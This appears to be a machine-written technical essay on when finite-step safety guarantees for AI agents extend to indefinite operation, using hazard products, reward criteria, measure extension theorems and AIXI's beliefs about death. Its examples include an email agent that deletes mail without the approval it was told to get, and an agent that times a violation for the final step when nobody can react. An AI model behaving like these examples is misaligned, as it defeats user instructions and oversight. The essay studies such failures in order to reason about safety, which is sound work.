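# When guarantees about an agent over finite horizons carry over to indefinite operation

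## What would it mean for a guarantee to hold indefinitely?

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. People test an agent, model it or prove something about it over a limited number of steps, and then often leave it running with no set end. Mathematicians, economists, computer scientists and people who test AI agents have each had to ask when a claim about the limited period also holds for indefinite operation.

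*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an email agent to clean out an inbox and tells it to get explicit approval before deleting anything. The agent behaves well at first. Then the conversation moves to other matters, the user returns to the inbox without repeating the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval. Suppose the developer had tested this agent for 1,000 steps, where a step is one observation and the action that follows it, and the agent had asked for approval every time. If the user then leaves it running indefinitely, how confident should they be that it will follow the rule at step 1,001, at step 100,000, or at every future step?

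Companies now build agents to run continuously. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a developers' guide to agents that "run indefinitely, deciding how and when to act across many sessions". *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider change as a move from conversational answers to persistent work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives long-running models "more opportunities to take unwanted actions".

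### Runs, policies and guarantees

A run is a continuous history of an agent acting and observing, counted in steps. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action from its history so far. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of the mathematics of sequential decisions, uses essentially this definition but restricts the history to what the agent can observe. Because of this restriction, if two runs look the same to the agent up to step 500, the policy gives the same action at step 501 in both, or the same odds if it involves chance, even if the developer plans to stop one run at step 600 and never stop the other.

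A policy and an environment (who writes to the inbox, how often, what they ask for) together determine a probability distribution over runs. A guarantee is a stated lower bound on the probability that a property holds over a run, such as "With probability at least 0.95, the agent deletes nothing without approval in its first 1,000 steps." A change in the environment can break a guarantee for runs of any length. That is a serious but separate problem, so we hold the environment fixed here to isolate the effect of length.

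### Four kinds of horizon

The horizon is the number of steps over which an agent plans, or over which someone judges or tests it. The important questions are whether there is such a number and who knows it.

An agent that knows when its task will end can keep track of how many steps remain, so its policy can treat the last step differently from all the others. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a doctor who has time for one test and then one treatment, and is therefore planning over two stages.

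A run can also have an end that is hidden from the agent. Suppose the developer decides to end a test after 1,000 steps and keeps that number out of everything the agent observes. The first 1,000 steps of a much longer run then have exactly the same probabilities as the test, because the policy cannot distinguish the two. If information about the end leaks, for example through a step counter in a log file, the probabilities can differ.

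With a random end, a run has a fixed probability of continuing after each step. If that probability is 0.99, the mean length is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, though half of all runs are over by step 69 and about 1 in 150 goes past step 500. The process has no memory, so an agent that has already done 300 steps will do another 100 on average, the same as at the start. This describes a machine that may break down at any moment and, roughly, an agent that works until its user intervenes. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), a summary of a report in Wired, OpenAI was testing a mode of its coding agent Codex that keeps working until someone explicitly puts it "to sleep".

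Finally, an agent's operation may have no end at all. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a legged robot's stabilising module, which cannot stop once the robot is stable because the robot would fall over. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), open-source software for running agents, also has no set end point. Its agent keeps generating thoughts when nobody has written to it, and a human message is one more observation in the stream. Most such software instead runs an agent until its task is done and then freezes it until the next request.

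Indefinite operation means any run with no end fixed in advance, whether it stops at a random time or never stops. The planning literature uses "indefinite horizon" more narrowly, for tasks that stop when the agent reaches a goal after a number of steps unknown beforehand. The "50% time horizon" used by the evaluation organisation METR is the time humans take to do tasks that an agent completes half the time, not the length of time for which the agent can run (Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

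The user of the email agent cannot say how long it will run, so a guarantee that requires a specific length is of little use to them. Although no machine runs forever, a guarantee about an endless run is useful because it covers every length.

### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the developer tells the user that the email agent is safe over the long run. This could mean at least three things.

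An indefinite guarantee could mean that, for every number of steps, the agent's probability of avoiding failure has some positive lower bound. For example, the agent might have at least a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an unapproved deletion, and at least a 36% chance of completing 10,000. These bounds can fall towards zero as the number of steps grows, so they can all be true of an agent that is certain to delete something without approval eventually.

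A much stronger claim is that one bound holds for all lengths. For example, the agent gets through 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 89%, and the same bound holds for a million steps or any other number. In English the two claims differ only in word order ("for every length there is a bound" and "there is a bound for every length"), which is probably why people confuse them.

Or the bound could hold for the endless run itself: with probability at least 89%, the agent never makes an unapproved deletion.

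For the email agent, the last two claims are equivalent. The event "no unapproved deletion in the first n steps" can only shrink as n grows, since a run that is clean up to step 2,000 was also clean up to step 1,000. The runs that are in this event for every n are exactly the runs with no unapproved deletion ever. By a standard property of probability, the probabilities of these shrinking events converge to the probability that no unapproved deletion ever happens, so if each of them is at least 89%, that probability is too. Shen and colleagues use the same step to get from "within n steps" to "ever".

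The argument requires a single probability distribution over endless runs that agrees with the distributions for every finite length. It also requires that the failure show up at some definite step, as a deletion does. Without this second requirement, a guarantee can hold for every finite length and still fail in an endless run. Suppose the user wants a summary of the week's email before the run ends, and the policy is to watch a countdown and send the summary at the last step. The summary arrives with 100% probability in a run of any finite length, but never arrives in a run with no last step. Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property, and only violations of safety properties always show up within finitely many steps.

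In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) certify safety and progress separately for the software that sits between an AI model and its tools. One certificate guarantees that the system stays within safe limits at every future step, for every action the AI model might propose and every disturbance included in their model of the system. Another guarantees that it reaches a verified goal within a finite number of steps in the worst case. They need both because such software can stay safe by stalling. For example, an email agent that asks for approval to delete messages and then never acts on the answer will make no unapproved deletions.

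### Hazard and survival

Breaking an agent's run into steps helps show which of these claims is true of it. The hazard at step t is the probability that the agent fails at that step, given that it has not failed before. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to the subject in medical statistics, stresses that when time comes in separate steps, hazard is a conditional probability and so lies between zero and one, unlike hazard in continuous time, which is a rate and can exceed one.

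The survival probability is the probability that no failure has occurred up to a given step. To survive n steps the agent must survive the first, then the second given the first, and so on. Writing $h_t$ for the hazard at step t, survival is therefore a product, the standard formula in works such as *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*:

$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

No independence between steps is needed, because each hazard is already conditional on what came before.

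If the email agent has a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step, it survives the 1,000-step test with probability 0.9999 to the power 1,000, which is 90.5%. So a developer who runs the test once will most likely see nothing wrong. Survival falls to 36.8% at 10,000 steps and to under 0.005% at 100,000. With any constant hazard above zero, the probability of survival approaches zero as the number of steps grows, though more slowly when the hazard is smaller.

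A falling hazard is not always enough to keep the probability of surviving forever above zero. Suppose the hazard at step t is 1/(t+1), so it is one half at the first step, one third at the second, and about 1 in 1,000 by the thousandth. The probability of surviving step t is then t/(t+1). Multiplying these probabilities over the first n steps gives 1/(n+1), because each numerator cancels the previous denominator. This goes to zero as n grows, so the agent is certain to fail eventually, even though its hazard falls toward zero.

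If the hazard is instead 1/(t+1)², it also starts fairly high, at one quarter. The product again cancels, this time to (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which falls towards one half as n grows, so half of all runs never fail.

| Hazard at step t | Survival at 1,000 steps | At 10,000 steps | At 100,000 steps | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% | 0 |
| 1/(t+1) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0 |
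| 1/(t+1)² | 50.05% | 50.005% | 50.0005% | 50% |

The probability of survival stays above zero in the limit exactly when no single hazard is 1 and the hazards have a finite sum. Because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the probability of surviving n steps is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazards, so it goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then from some step onward the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of failing anywhere in that remainder is at most their sum, so an agent that reaches that step survives the rest with probability above one half. If no hazard is 1, the probability of reaching that step is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so the overall probability of survival is also positive.

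Shen and colleagues prove a version of the first direction that suits real agents better, since a real agent's hazard depends on its whole history. Failure is certain if, for each step t, the hazard has a fixed lower bound that holds after every failure-free history, and these bounds have an infinite sum. They also show by counterexample that a positive hazard at every step does not make failure certain. If the hazard starts at one half and halves at each step, the agent survives forever with a probability of about 29%.

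The sum can be finite for ordinary reasons. Suppose the email agent has a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 until step 5,000, when the user takes away its permission to delete. All later hazards are zero, and the probability that it never makes an unapproved deletion is 0.9999 to the power 5,000, or 60.7%. The definition of a step also matters. Shen and colleagues' result applies to occasions when a violation is possible, not to turns of conversation. If the agent spends 49 steps out of 50 discussing Japanese literature, the 1,000-step test contains 20 such occasions.

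Many published safety criteria set only an upper bound on the hazard. Under one definition in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), an agent is safe for a certain class of inputs if the probability of a first dangerous action at each step is at most some number λ. The probability of surviving n steps is then at least (1 − λ)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. This doesn't mean the agent will eventually fail, because the true hazards may be far below λ and have a finite sum. A fixed upper bound therefore can't show either that failure is certain or that the agent may last forever. Showing the first requires a positive lower bound on the hazards, and showing the second requires an upper bound that falls fast enough over time.

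A fixed ceiling on the hazard at each step is still useful if the run ends at a random time. If the hazard is 1 in 10,000 and the run continues after each step with probability 0.99, the chance of an unapproved deletion before the run stops is just under 1%, compared with 100% over an endless run. If the continuation probability is 0.99999, which gives a mean length of 100,000 steps, the chance is about 91%. So for an agent with a constant hazard, the guarantee depends largely on how soon somebody is likely to turn it off.

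### Adding up rewards

Often a guarantee is that the agent does well enough, rather than that it avoids a failure. Decision theory measures how well an agent does by reward, a number the agent receives at each step. There are three common ways to combine a run's rewards into one score. Total reward is the sum over all steps. Discounted reward is a sum in which later rewards count less, according to a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.99, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by 0.99, the third by 0.99 squared, and so on. Average reward is the total divided by the number of steps, or the limit of that ratio if the run has no end.

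*General Discounting versus Average Reward* starts from the fact that total and average reward rank policies identically over a fixed number of steps. Over an endless run, the total may not distinguish between policies, since one that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 2 both earn infinitely much. Discounting fixes this because the sum is finite when rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, as textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explain. The discount factor can also be interpreted as the chance that the run continues, or "a probability of living another step", as Kaelbling, Littman and Moore put it in *Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the same expected score as adding up undiscounted rewards in a run that continues with probability 0.99 after each step.

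The choice of criterion can determine what the agent should do. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three possible first actions. Over five steps, the first action is best because it earns 6 and the others earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is narrowly best, with 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. By average reward, the third is best, with 11 per step.

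None of the three scores rules out a terrible outcome. A single loss, however large, doesn't affect the average over an endless run, because it is divided by an ever-growing number of steps. An email agent that deletes ten years of correspondence on its first day and then works perfectly has the same long-run average as one that never did. Discounting gives little weight to distant losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 1,000 steps from now counts for about one part in 23,000 of its size. So an agent can have an excellent guarantee on its reward over indefinite operation without any useful guarantee on its hazard.

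### What might carry over

Beliefs, best behaviour and test results might each carry over from limited runs to an endless one. If someone can put a probability on everything that might happen within n steps, for every n, it takes some mathematics to say when those probabilities determine what to believe about an endless run. Someone else might work out the best policy for 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000, and hope that the answers approach a policy that is also best when there is no last step. The agent that saves its summary for the final moment suggests that this will not always work.

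Test results are a harder case because the tester has seen only some run lengths. For example, two email agents could each have a hazard of 1 in 10,000 of making an unapproved deletion at each of the first 1,000 steps. The first agent's hazard then stays constant, while the second's falls by 1% at every later step. Over a 1,000-step test, their behaviour has exactly the same probabilities, and each passes 90.5% of the time. But the first is certain to make an unapproved deletion eventually, while the second has an 89.6% chance of never making one.

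## When do beliefs about every finite run fix a belief about the endless one?

The two email agents just described behave identically for 1,000 steps and differently afterwards, so a belief about 1,000-step runs can't settle what happens in an endless one. But suppose the developer had a belief about runs of every length, with a probability for everything that could happen in 10 steps, in 1,000, in a million and so on. Together, these would fix a belief about the endless run, provided that they are consistent with one another and that we assume an axiom of probability that not everyone accepts.

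### The consistency condition

Write $x_t$ for what happens at step t, meaning the agent's observation and its action. Let $P_n(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the probability that a run of n steps goes exactly this way. The beliefs form a consistent family if, for every n and every history,

$$\sum_{x_{n+1}} P_{n+1}(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_{n+1}) = P_n(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The belief about n + 1 steps, summed over the possible outcomes of the last step, must equal the belief about n steps. If the developer thinks a 1,000-step run has a 90.5% chance of being clean, their belief about 1,001-step runs must also give the first 1,000 steps a 90.5% chance of being clean.

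Beliefs about finite runs can all come from one belief about endless runs only if they are consistent, because cutting an endless run at step n + 1 and then at step n gives the same result as cutting it directly at step n.

Some families of beliefs about finite runs are not consistent with any belief about endless runs. For example, a developer might be certain, for each n, that a run of n steps contains exactly one violation, at step n, perhaps because the agent can see a countdown and deletes the inbox when nobody has time to react. Each belief is sound by itself, since its probabilities add up to 1 and it may well be true for an agent with a countdown. But the 1,000-step belief puts a violation at step 1,000, and the 1,001-step belief rules out a violation there, so no belief about endless runs can agree with both.

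Taking a limit doesn't help. The probability that the first 1,000 steps are clean is 0 in a run of 1,000 steps and 1 in every longer run, so its limit is 1. The same is true for any other number of steps. These limits form a consistent family, and the only endless-run belief that fits them is that no violation ever occurs, even though every finite run is certain to contain one. The limit correctly describes any fixed stretch of steps in a long enough run, because the violation comes after that stretch.

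### Kolmogorov's extension theorem

Consistency is enough in almost every case of practical interest. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1933 that if the outcomes at each step are real numbers, exactly one probability distribution over endless runs agrees with all of a given consistent family. UCLA's *MATH 275D notes* (2025), from a graduate course in probability, prove this for a wider class of outcomes that includes every finite or countable set. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), the British mathematician Percy Daniell had proved a closely related theorem in 1919, though he was not thinking about probability. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof of Kolmogorov's theorem.

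The proof starts with events that depend on only finitely many steps, such as "no unapproved deletion in the first 1,000 steps". The belief about 1,000-step runs gives this event a probability, and by consistency the belief about any longer run gives it the same one. It is harder to assign probabilities to events that depend on every step, such as "no unapproved deletion ever". A standard result in measure theory makes this possible under one condition. Whenever finite-step events $B_1 \supseteq B_2 \supseteq \cdots$ have no endless run common to all of them, their probabilities must shrink to zero.

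When each step has finitely many possible outcomes, this condition holds automatically. Suppose the steps are tokens, the word fragments from a fixed vocabulary that language models read and write, and none of the events $B_n$ is empty. If we pick one endless run from each event, infinitely many of these runs must begin with the same token, because the vocabulary is finite. Among those, infinitely many must also share a second token, and so on. Together, these shared tokens form an endless run.

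Each $B_n$ depends only on the first k steps of a run, for some k. Infinitely many of the picked runs share those k steps with the new run, and at least one of them was picked from a later event, which lies inside $B_n$. That picked run is in $B_n$, so the new run is too. The new run therefore belongs to every $B_n$. So if no run belongs to all the events in such a sequence, one of the events must be empty, and the probabilities are exactly zero from that event on. *Method I revisited* (Badger, 2026) generalizes this argument by replacing the finite vocabulary with compact spaces.

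If emails can have any length, the agent has countably infinitely many possible observations at each step. The theorem still holds because finitely many emails account for nearly all of the probability at any one step. The proof in UCLA's notes supposes that every event has probability at least ε and restricts each one to a compact part. This removes less than ε/4 of probability for the first event, less than ε/8 for the next, and so on. At least ε/2 remains, so the earlier argument still applies.

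### When consistency is not enough

Badger warns that probabilities can add up correctly at every finite stage without coming from any probability distribution. For example, suppose someone is certain that an unknown number lies in the interval from 0 up to but not including 1/2, in the right half of that interval, in the right half of that half, and so on. No number lies in all of these intervals, because they shrink toward 1/2 and none contains it. The same beliefs cause no trouble if the outcomes are endless sequences of answers, because "left, right, right, right, …" is one of those sequences and can have all the probability.

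Sparre Andersen and Jessen (1948) showed in *On the Introduction of Measures in Infinite Product Sets* that the same thing can happen to runs. They divide a circle into infinitely many pieces that are rotated copies of each other, so irregular that they have no well-defined length. The outcome of each step is a point on the circle. At each step the outcome cannot lie in one of the pieces, and every piece is excluded at some step. The belief is that all the outcomes are the same point, equally likely to be anywhere on the circle.

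Over any finite number of steps, only finitely many pieces of the circle are excluded. Any collection of arcs covering the remaining points has a total length of at least 1, so the set of those points can have probability 1. For every n, the first n outcomes are therefore equal with probability 1, and the beliefs for different lengths are consistent. But in an endless run every point is eventually excluded, so the outcomes can't all be equal.

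The result was a surprise at the time. Sparre Andersen and Jessen note that the American probabilist Joseph Doob and Sparre Andersen himself had both published incomplete proofs that such an extension always exists. The result matters little for agents, though. The construction needs uncountably many outcomes per step and sets with no well-defined length. UCLA's notes describe such problems as having "little bearing on 'practical' questions", and an agent that reads and writes text can't run into them.

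### From a policy and an environment to one distribution

A developer usually starts with a policy and an environment, which together give the probability of whatever comes next, rather than a separate belief for each run length. A theorem that Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949 applies directly to this case.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem starts from a rule for each step that turns the history so far into a probability distribution for what comes next. For any starting point, there is exactly one distribution over endless runs that, for every n, gives the first n steps the probabilities obtained by applying the rules in order. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) states this result and describes a computer-checked proof. The theorem makes no special assumption about the outcomes. It requires well-behaved probabilities instead of the well-behaved outcome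 spaces that Kolmogorov's theorem requires, according to the Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Building Processes by Conditioning*.

The proof again takes a shrinking sequence of finite-step events, each with probability at least ε, and shows that some endless run belongs to all of them. The probability of each event is an average over the possible outcomes of the first step. Since these averages never fall below ε, there is some first outcome after which every event still has a conditional probability of at least ε. Repeating this reasoning from that outcome gives a second outcome, then a third, and so on, producing an endless run that lies in every event. The argument doesn't apply to Sparre Andersen and Jessen's example because the conditional probabilities it needs don't exist there.

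For an agent, let $h_{t-1}$ be the history before step t, $\mu$ the environment and $\pi$ the policy. The probability that a run begins with the observations and actions $o_1a_1\cdots o_na_n$ is

$$P_n(o_1a_1\cdots o_na_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\mu(o_t\mid h_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t).$$

To check consistency, we sum the formula for n + 1 steps over the last action. The policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor disappears. Summing over the last observation removes the environment's factor in the same way and leaves $P_n$. So a policy and an environment together define exactly one probability distribution over endless runs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) begin their theory of agents that predict themselves from this fact in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to another process of this form,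 in which an optimisation algorithm chooses where to query a function and gets back a noisy answer.

This also explains the family in which the only violation comes at the last step. A single policy in a single environment can't produce that family, so an agent that behaves this way must be getting information about the length of the run.

### Countable additivity

Both theorems produce countably additive distributions, which means that if infinitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. For example, an agent that eventually makes an unapproved deletion makes its first one at step 1, step 2, step 3, or some later step. If the probability that the first deletion comes at step n is $1/2^{n+1}$, the probability of an eventual deletion is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

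The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti accepted this rule only for finitely many events. He treated probabilities as the odds at which a person would bet, and no finite set of bets forces a sure loss on someone who breaks the infinite version. His best-known example is a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely to win. Each number must have probability zero, since equal positive probabilities would eventually add up to more than 1, but some number is certain to win.

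Without countable additivity, beliefs about finite runs only loosely constrain beliefs about endless ones. In the deletion example, the probability of an eventual deletion can be anything from 1/2 to 1. It can't be lower than 1/2 because it must be at least the probability of a deletion within n steps, for every n. Even if every finite run is clean with probability 1, the probability of an eventual deletion could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone could consistently be certain that a violation will occur and also certain, for any given step, that it will not have occurred by then. Such beliefs are one way to take the limit of the family with its violation at the last step and keep the violation.

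The earlier argument that a bound of 89% for every length is also a bound for the endless run depends on countable additivity too, because the convergence it used is the same axiom in another form. For de Finetti, "at least 89% for every length" and "at least 89% for ever" would be separate claims. The argument about tokens shows that exactly one countably additive belief about endless runs is available, but not that anybody has to adopt it, so it doesn't refute him.

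Still, there is a good reason to adopt it for safety properties. The alternatives give positive probability to a deletion happening at some step without giving that probability to any particular steps. It's hard to see what this would mean for a real inbox.

### Beliefs that lose probability

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the probabilities of all possible finite texts can add up to less than 1, because some probability can "leak" to texts that never end. If a model that reaches token t stops there with probability $1/(t+1)^2$, then half of the probability leaks, by the same arithmetic as for the agent with that hazard. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that, as with hazards, nothing leaks if the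 chances of stopping add up to infinity. Du and colleagues prove that many popular kinds of language model do not leak.

A leaking language model still has consistent beliefs, because the probability missing from finite texts belongs to endless ones. Some theories of ideal prediction give up consistency itself. They use semimeasures, which replace the equality in the consistency condition with an inequality:

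$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa).$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the history begins with x, and xa is x followed by one more symbol a. The semimeasure loss at x is $\nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa)$. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple example in which the empty history has probability 1 and every string of $n \geq 1$ binary digits has probability $2^{-n-1}$. The $2^n$ strings of length n together have probability 1/2, so the loss is 1/2 at the empty history and zero at every longer one.

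People accept beliefs that lose probability because of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of every program that could be generating the data and gives simpler programs more weight. Some of these programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of them, so the average has to include them, and it loses probability whenever one stops printing. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to an interactive version of this average, so its beliefs lose probability too.

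The missing probability is easy to put back formally. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure that assigns probability 1 to the empty history corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and endless histories together, if $\nu(x)$ is still the probability that the history begins with x. Under this distribution, the probability that the history stops at x is the loss at x. The disagreement is about what it means for a history to stop.

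### Loss as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, where death means that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward at every step. Whether the agent avoids or seeks death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids it. If all rewards are negative, the same agent seeks death as soon as it can, because zero is better than any reward it could get by staying alive.

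They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying at the next step goes to zero, whatever the true risk. They compare the true environment, which carries some risk of death, with a safe version that rescales the probabilities of the outcomes the agent survives so that they add up to 1 at every step. Each time the agent survives a risky step, its belief in the true environment falls relative to its belief in the safe version. Only the agent's death could count as evidence the other way, and the agent learns nothing after it dies.

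This effect can be strong. Suppose an agent faces a 1% risk of death at each step but starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk is 1% or zero. If it survives 500 steps, it will assign a probability of only about 0.65% to the 1% risk, and it will estimate its risk of death at the next step as about 1 in 15,000. Only about 0.66% of such agents survive that long. A developer who watched many of them from outside could easily estimate the risk by counting the deaths.

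The limit theorem requires the true environment to be computable, and its proof relies on Solomonoff's particular way of weighting programs, so it does not cover every agent that averages over environments. If the true risk stays at 1%, an endless run has probability zero, so a statement about what almost always happens in the limit holds trivially. The theorem is still informative about survivors, even where hardly any agents survive, because the step-by-step shift towards the safe version happens on every finite history, and the estimated risk goes to zero with probability 1 if the histories come from the safe version.

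The result also covers only the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay put, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence that cliffs are harmless. In their words, AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

### Loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the lost probability has much to do with death, and say they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program in the average that goes silent may just have been a poor predictor. On their alternative reading, the lost probability is ignorance about how the run continues. The agent's belief is then a set of probability distributions, each dividing the lost probability differently among the possible continuations.

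An agent whose beliefs form a set of probability distributions needs a rule for making decisions. One such rule, the Choquet integral, values each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. If no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives zero reward at every remaining step. Death is also worth zero on the other reading, so the two readings give every policy the same value.

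With other rewards they can recommend different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always earns 1, while action 2 earns 2 but ends the interaction half of the time before paying anything. The reward at step t counts for $2^{-t}$ of its size. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the ending is death, always taking action 2 is worth only

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3},$$

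where one factor of $2^{-t}$ is the discount and the other is the probability of having survived. So the agent should choose action 1. If the loss is ignorance, the run goes on in some unknown way after the predictions stop, and the worst it can pay is 1 per step, since zero is not a possible reward here. This adds another 2/3, which brings the value of action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

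Neither reading is clearly right. The death reading suits an agent that can actually be switched off. The ignorance reading better matches the source of the loss in Solomonoff induction, but, as Wyeth and Hutter admit, ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

A simpler repair, which Solomonoff proposed, is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Rescaling can change what a predictor is able to learn. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) adapt an earlier result about sequences of binary digits in which every second digit copies the one before it. For some such sequences, the rescaled predictor becomes permanently confident about the copied digits, but the unscaled Solomonoff predictor never does.

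### Learning about the near future and the whole future

So far the beliefs have mostly been given in advance, but someone who watches an agent run can also hope to correct a mistaken belief. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result of this kind, known as merging of opinions. Suppose that every event with positive probability in truth also has positive probability under the observer's initial belief. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the observer's forecasts and the true probabilities, taken over all future events, goes to zero. This includes events that depend on the entire endless future, such as "no violation ever".

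An easy way to meet the condition is to spread the initial belief over a list of hypotheses and give the true one some positive weight $w$. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the observer's total prediction loss over the endless run is then at most proportional to $\log(1/w)$, so even a tiny $w$ adds fairly little loss. This doesn't require assuming that the future resembles the past, because the hypotheses can describe changing environments.

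The hard part is making sure an agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. Suppose two agents are learning about each other. The first agent's best policy depends on its list of hypotheses about the second. If the second agent adds that policy to its own list, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The first agent's list may not include this new policy. AIXI has this problem because its list includes only environments of a certain degree of computability, and an environment containing another AIXI is not among them. Meulemans and colleagues describe later constructions that solve the problem with a larger list, but the agents in them are idealised and far beyond any real computer.

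Kalai and Lehrer also studied a less demanding condition, weak merging, which requires only that forecasts for the next step, or for any fixed number of steps, become accurate. This may be all that matters to an observer who discounts the future, but it can be useless to one who wants to know whether an agent is safe indefinitely.

Suppose that the email agent is in truth always safe, and that the observer believes it has a hazard of 1/(t+1) at step t. After t clean steps, the observer's probability of a violation in the next k steps is

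$$1-\frac{t+1}{t+2}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+3}\cdots\frac{t+k}{t+k+1}=\frac{k}{t+k+1}.$$

The probability of a violation in the next 100 steps is about 50% after 100 clean steps, 1% after 10,000 and 0.01% after a million. For any fixed k, the probability of a violation in the next k steps goes to the correct value, zero, as clean steps accumulate. But after any given number of clean steps, it goes to 1 as k grows. The observer therefore always gives "safe for ever" a probability of zero, even after a million clean steps. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose condition fails here because "safe for ever" has a true probability of 1 but a probability of 0 under the initial belief.

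An observer would naturally arrive at exactly these hazards by assuming that the agent's hazard is constant but unknown, and starting with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. This gives no weight to a hazard of exactly zero. If the observer instead gives zero a weight of 1% and spreads the other 99% as before, their probability for "safe for ever" reaches 50% after 98 clean steps and 91% after 1,000. But an agent with a constant hazard of one in a million would also get through 1,000 steps without a violation 99.9% of the time. The observer would then be 91% confident that this agent is safe for ever, although it is certain to fail eventually.

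## Why does the best behaviour depend on how much time is left?

Someone with sound beliefs about runs of every length still has to work out what the agent should do, and the best action can change with the number of steps left. This is true even when the agent acts alone and has no partner to cheat in the last round.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and at any point it can stop earning for three steps to install an upgrade that lets it earn 2 per step afterwards. If T steps remain, upgrading immediately earns 2(T − 3) and never upgrading earns T, so the upgrade is worth it only when more than 6 steps remain. With exactly 6 left, the two choices earn the same. Delaying the upgrade doesn't help, because each step of delay earns 1 now and loses 2 later.

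### Working back from the last step

Backward induction finds the best action at the last step, then uses that answer to find the best action at the step before, and so on back to the start. Let $V_k$ be the most that the machine can earn with k steps left if it has no upgrade yet. With one or two steps left there is no time to finish an upgrade, so $V_1 = 1$ and $V_2 = 2$. From three steps upwards,

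$$V_k = \max\{\,1 + V_{k-1},\; 2(k-3)\,\}.$$

The agent can work for one more step and then do whatever is best, or it can upgrade now. Working first gives 3, 4 and 5 with three, four and five steps left, and both options give 6 with six left. With seven left, working first gives 1 + 6 = 7 and upgrading now gives 8. Upgrading now remains better by 1 for every larger number of steps left.

Backward induction saves a lot of work in bigger problems. With two possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are over a million sequences of actions, but backward induction only compares two actions per state per step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, give a computer-checked proof that backward induction finds the best policy even when actions have random outcomes.

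The machine should upgrade with seven steps left but not with five, even though it is in the same state in both cases. A policy that ignores the number of steps left must get one of them wrong. If the machine starts with 100 steps, it upgrades immediately and the problem rarely arises. But if an accident destroyed the upgrade with five steps left, installing another would be a mistake.

### Discounting and no last step

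In an endless run with discount factor γ, never upgrading is worth 1/(1 − γ) and upgrading at once is worth 2γ³/(1 − γ). Upgrading is better when 2γ³ is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.794. The best choice no longer depends on the time step, because the future looks the same from every step. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that every endless discounted problem with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that applies one rule at every step.

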